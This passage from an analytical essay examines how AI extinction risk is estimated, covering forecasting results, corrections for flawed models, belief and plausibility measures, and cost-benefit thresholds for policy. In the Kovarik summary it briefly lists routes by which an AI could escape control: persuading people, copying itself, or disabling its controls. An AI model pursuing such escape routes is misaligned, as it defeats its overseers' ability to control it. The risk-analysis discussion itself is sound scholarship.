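Short-term questions provide some evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted to know whether short-term accuracy was linked to people's long-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects from carbon capture to AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on those questions, so the results don't help in choosing between the two groups' median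 probabilities of AI extinction, which differ by a factor of eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can help policymakers by predicting milestones, such as AI's effects on employment. But the forecasting question has to be worded to capture something that matters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people put the chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

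Forecasters can also use milestones to correct the early steps of a chain model. Someone who expects few serious AI accidents can be proved wrong within years. But superforecasters and experts already largely agree about accidents. They disagree about how often an accident would grow into a global catastrophe, and a record of smaller accidents is much weaker evidence about that.

### Allowing for a wrong model

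A forecaster who relies on a model also has to consider that the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

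Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. That possibility alone adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, which makes it about a thousand times the report's.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

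Ord and colleagues also describe the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Physicists had calculated that the risk of it creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The machine had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument did not account for survivorship bias. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, but nobody knew the flaw was harmless when the machine started.

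The same correction makes a tiny estimate of AI risk hard to defend. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's questions gave 0.00002%. If someone accepts his reasoning but thinks it has a 10% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 1% if it were, their estimate should be 0.1%, or 5,000 times his (calculated). The correction lowers very high estimates. A 95% chance of doom falls to 78% if the argument for it has a 20% chance of being flawed and the risk would be 10% if it were (calculated).

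Ord and colleagues say that correcting for a possible flaw in the model matters little for moderate estimates, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true only if a flaw is very unlikely. For a model of AI catastrophe, a 30% chance of a serious structural mistake seems reasonable. An estimate of 5% then becomes 3.8% if the risk under a flawed model is 1%, and 9.5% if that risk is 20% (calculated).

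A model can't be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore point out that anyone who makes this correction ends up with a guess. Their objection has more force against a claim of 5% than against a claim of one in a billion, because almost any plausible guess would overturn the latter. Ord and colleagues also allow for their own method being wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the estimate would still be about one in ten million.

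Independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would decay, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, which makes them easier to rule out. They also argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that still exist. An AI developer could similarly try to argue separately that a system lacks dangerous abilities, lacks harmful goals and couldn't get past its controls. If each argument has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000. A 1% chance of a single mistake that undermines all three would raise that to about 1% (calculated).

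### What risk analysts can model so far

It may be difficult to build any model that tests the argument for extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model needs before it can inform the debate over whether virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this claim is true.

They compare this to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't help, however accurate its other details are. For AI, a useful model has to meet several conditions:

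- Human concepts such as "harm" must arise from more basic parts of the model. An AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" proves nothing.
- The AI must be able to take apart or alter almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, disabling its controls or using effects its designers didn't foresee.

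The modellers must also have tried to represent the real world reasonably accurately. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy, and each added condition makes this harder. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger could be real but undetectable by current scientific methods, because testing it by experiment might mean building the dangerous system. They allow that smaller questions may prove manageable. Carlsmith's chain isn't a model in this sense, because it gives a probability to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build but contains no goals or environment from which anyone could derive that probability.

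Regulators already want numerical estimates of AI risk. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Their September paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident into component failures because they can largely list in advance what might fail. Such a list is much harder to complete for AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings.

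Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals. In the first, analysts write specific scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. In the second, they use Bayesian networks to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated probabilities for such networks, as Pilditch's 30 judged entries illustrate.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that writers produce detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government required them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

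Independence between the two groups is valuable partly because a vivid story can seem more probable to the person who wrote it, even though each added detail makes it less probable by requiring more things to happen. The process also discourages people from assuming that something can't happen because it never has. But it can't show how much risk lies in scenarios nobody has thought of, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that deep ambiguity would remain. Extinction is also an awkward case for underwriters because no one would be left to make a claim.

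The newest of these papers, Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), uses no probabilities. It traces how an initial failure might spread, escape intervention and leave humanity unable to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki call this failure-mode analysis, but unlike engineers using the standard method, they don't score how often each failure occurs or how easily people would detect it. They describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, and acknowledge that neither has an agreed unit of measurement. Even a widening gap would not prove that controls are inadequate, because they might have started with a large margin. The paper can help researchers find a missing step in an argument for extinction, but it provides no way to turn that argument into a percentage.

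### Ranges, belief and plausibility

An analyst who can't defend a single prior can use *robust Bayesian analysis*, which means updating each of a set of reasonable priors and reporting the range of posteriors. The likelihood ratio can also be a range. With priors from 1% to 10% and ratios from 3 to 10, the posterior runs from 2.9% to 53%. If every posterior in the range supports the same action, the choice among these priors doesn't affect the decision.

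The method still requires a judgement about which priors to include. If the analyst allows every prior between 0% and 100%, the posteriors span the same range whatever the evidence, so the analyst learns nothing from it. Narrowing the set avoids this but brings back the argument over reference classes. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single point within it, much as with partial identification in economics, but the ends of the range are also estimates.

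*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two other numbers. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *Plausibility* is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 17%. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 67%. If you assume that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones, the probability is 33%.

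Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert who reports a probability of 25% could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The ratio of evidence for catastrophe to evidence against it is the same in both cases, but in the second the expert admits to knowing almost nothing.

His main example combines the opinions of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The result depends on what the analyst does with the other 85% and 80%, and on the rule for combining the two opinions.

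| Treatment of the remainder | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Experts treated as only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |

In the second and third rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. They conflict on the remaining 0.29. Yager's rule counts that weight as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.71, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%, for catastrophe.

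Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because in this case it matches Bayes' theorem with a prior of 50%, so both experts count as evidence against catastrophe. If each had started from a 1% prior and reached their figure through independent evidence, their opinions would count strongly in favour, and the combined probability would be 81% (calculated). The result is still sensitive to the prior, but readers are less likely to notice the prior because it is inside the combination rule.

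Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have more practice with probabilities. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the rules, is that policymakers should keep asking experts for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and against it. The answers could show whether two people disagree about the danger itself or about how much anyone knows.

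### When a disagreement changes the decision

Neither a range nor a Plausibility figure tells a government what to do. For that it also needs to know what a measure costs and how much it helps. If the goal is to minimise expected losses, a measure is worth taking when:

probability of catastrophe > cost / (share of risk removed × loss)

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000 units. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of the loss is above 1%. A larger measure that costs 100 units and removes half of the risk is worth its cost only if that probability is above 20%. The table gives the calculated expected benefit of each measure.

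| Probability of catastrophe | Benefit of the 1-unit measure | Benefit of the 100-unit measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 25 |
| 40% | 40 | 200 |

A disagreement about the probability of extinction affects the decision on a measure only if the threshold for supporting it falls between the two estimates. People who put the risk at 2% and 40% can both support the small measure, although their estimates differ by a factor of 20, but they would disagree about the large one. People who put it at 0.1% and 5% would disagree about the small measure and both reject the large one.

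The measure's effect can be as uncertain as the risk. If the 1-unit measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, its threshold rises from 1% to 10%. Malcolm Sharpe, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil, adds that AI risk without any mitigation may be impossible to define. Companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so there is no clear boundary between ordinary product development and safety work. A forecast that already assumes certain precautions can't be used to argue that they are unnecessary.

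Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, another commenter, replies that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. Refusing a measure also relies on an estimate. A government that turns down the 1-unit measure on grounds of cost is acting as if the probability were below 1%.

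The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the burden of proof falls on those who would ignore the risk, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. To the objection that AI has no objective probabilities, he replies that decision-makers often have to rely on experts' judgement. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, though no one had run large statistical trials to settle the matter. But the engineers who opposed the launch had designed the part that failed, and Price accepts that expertise on AI is less clear-cut.

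Price and his opponents are partly discussing different measures. He wants institutions to take the danger seriously, which imposes little burden, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly resisting restrictions that could impose a heavy one. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. At that probability and a loss of 1,000 units, the 1-unit measure would bring an expected benefit of only 0.00001 units (calculated). A risk slightly above the limit would therefore be unacceptable by Price's standard but would not justify even this measure.

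That conclusion changes if the loss includes all future generations. If the loss is a billion units instead of 1,000, the threshold for the 1-unit measure falls to 1 in 100 million, and even the college graduates' median of 1 in 30 million would justify it (calculated). Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God even if the chance that God exists is tiny. Price replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but that answers the objection only if the claims deserve some trust. With so much at stake, a slight chance that the measure backfires matters too. If it is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, its expected benefit is zero whatever the probability of catastrophe.
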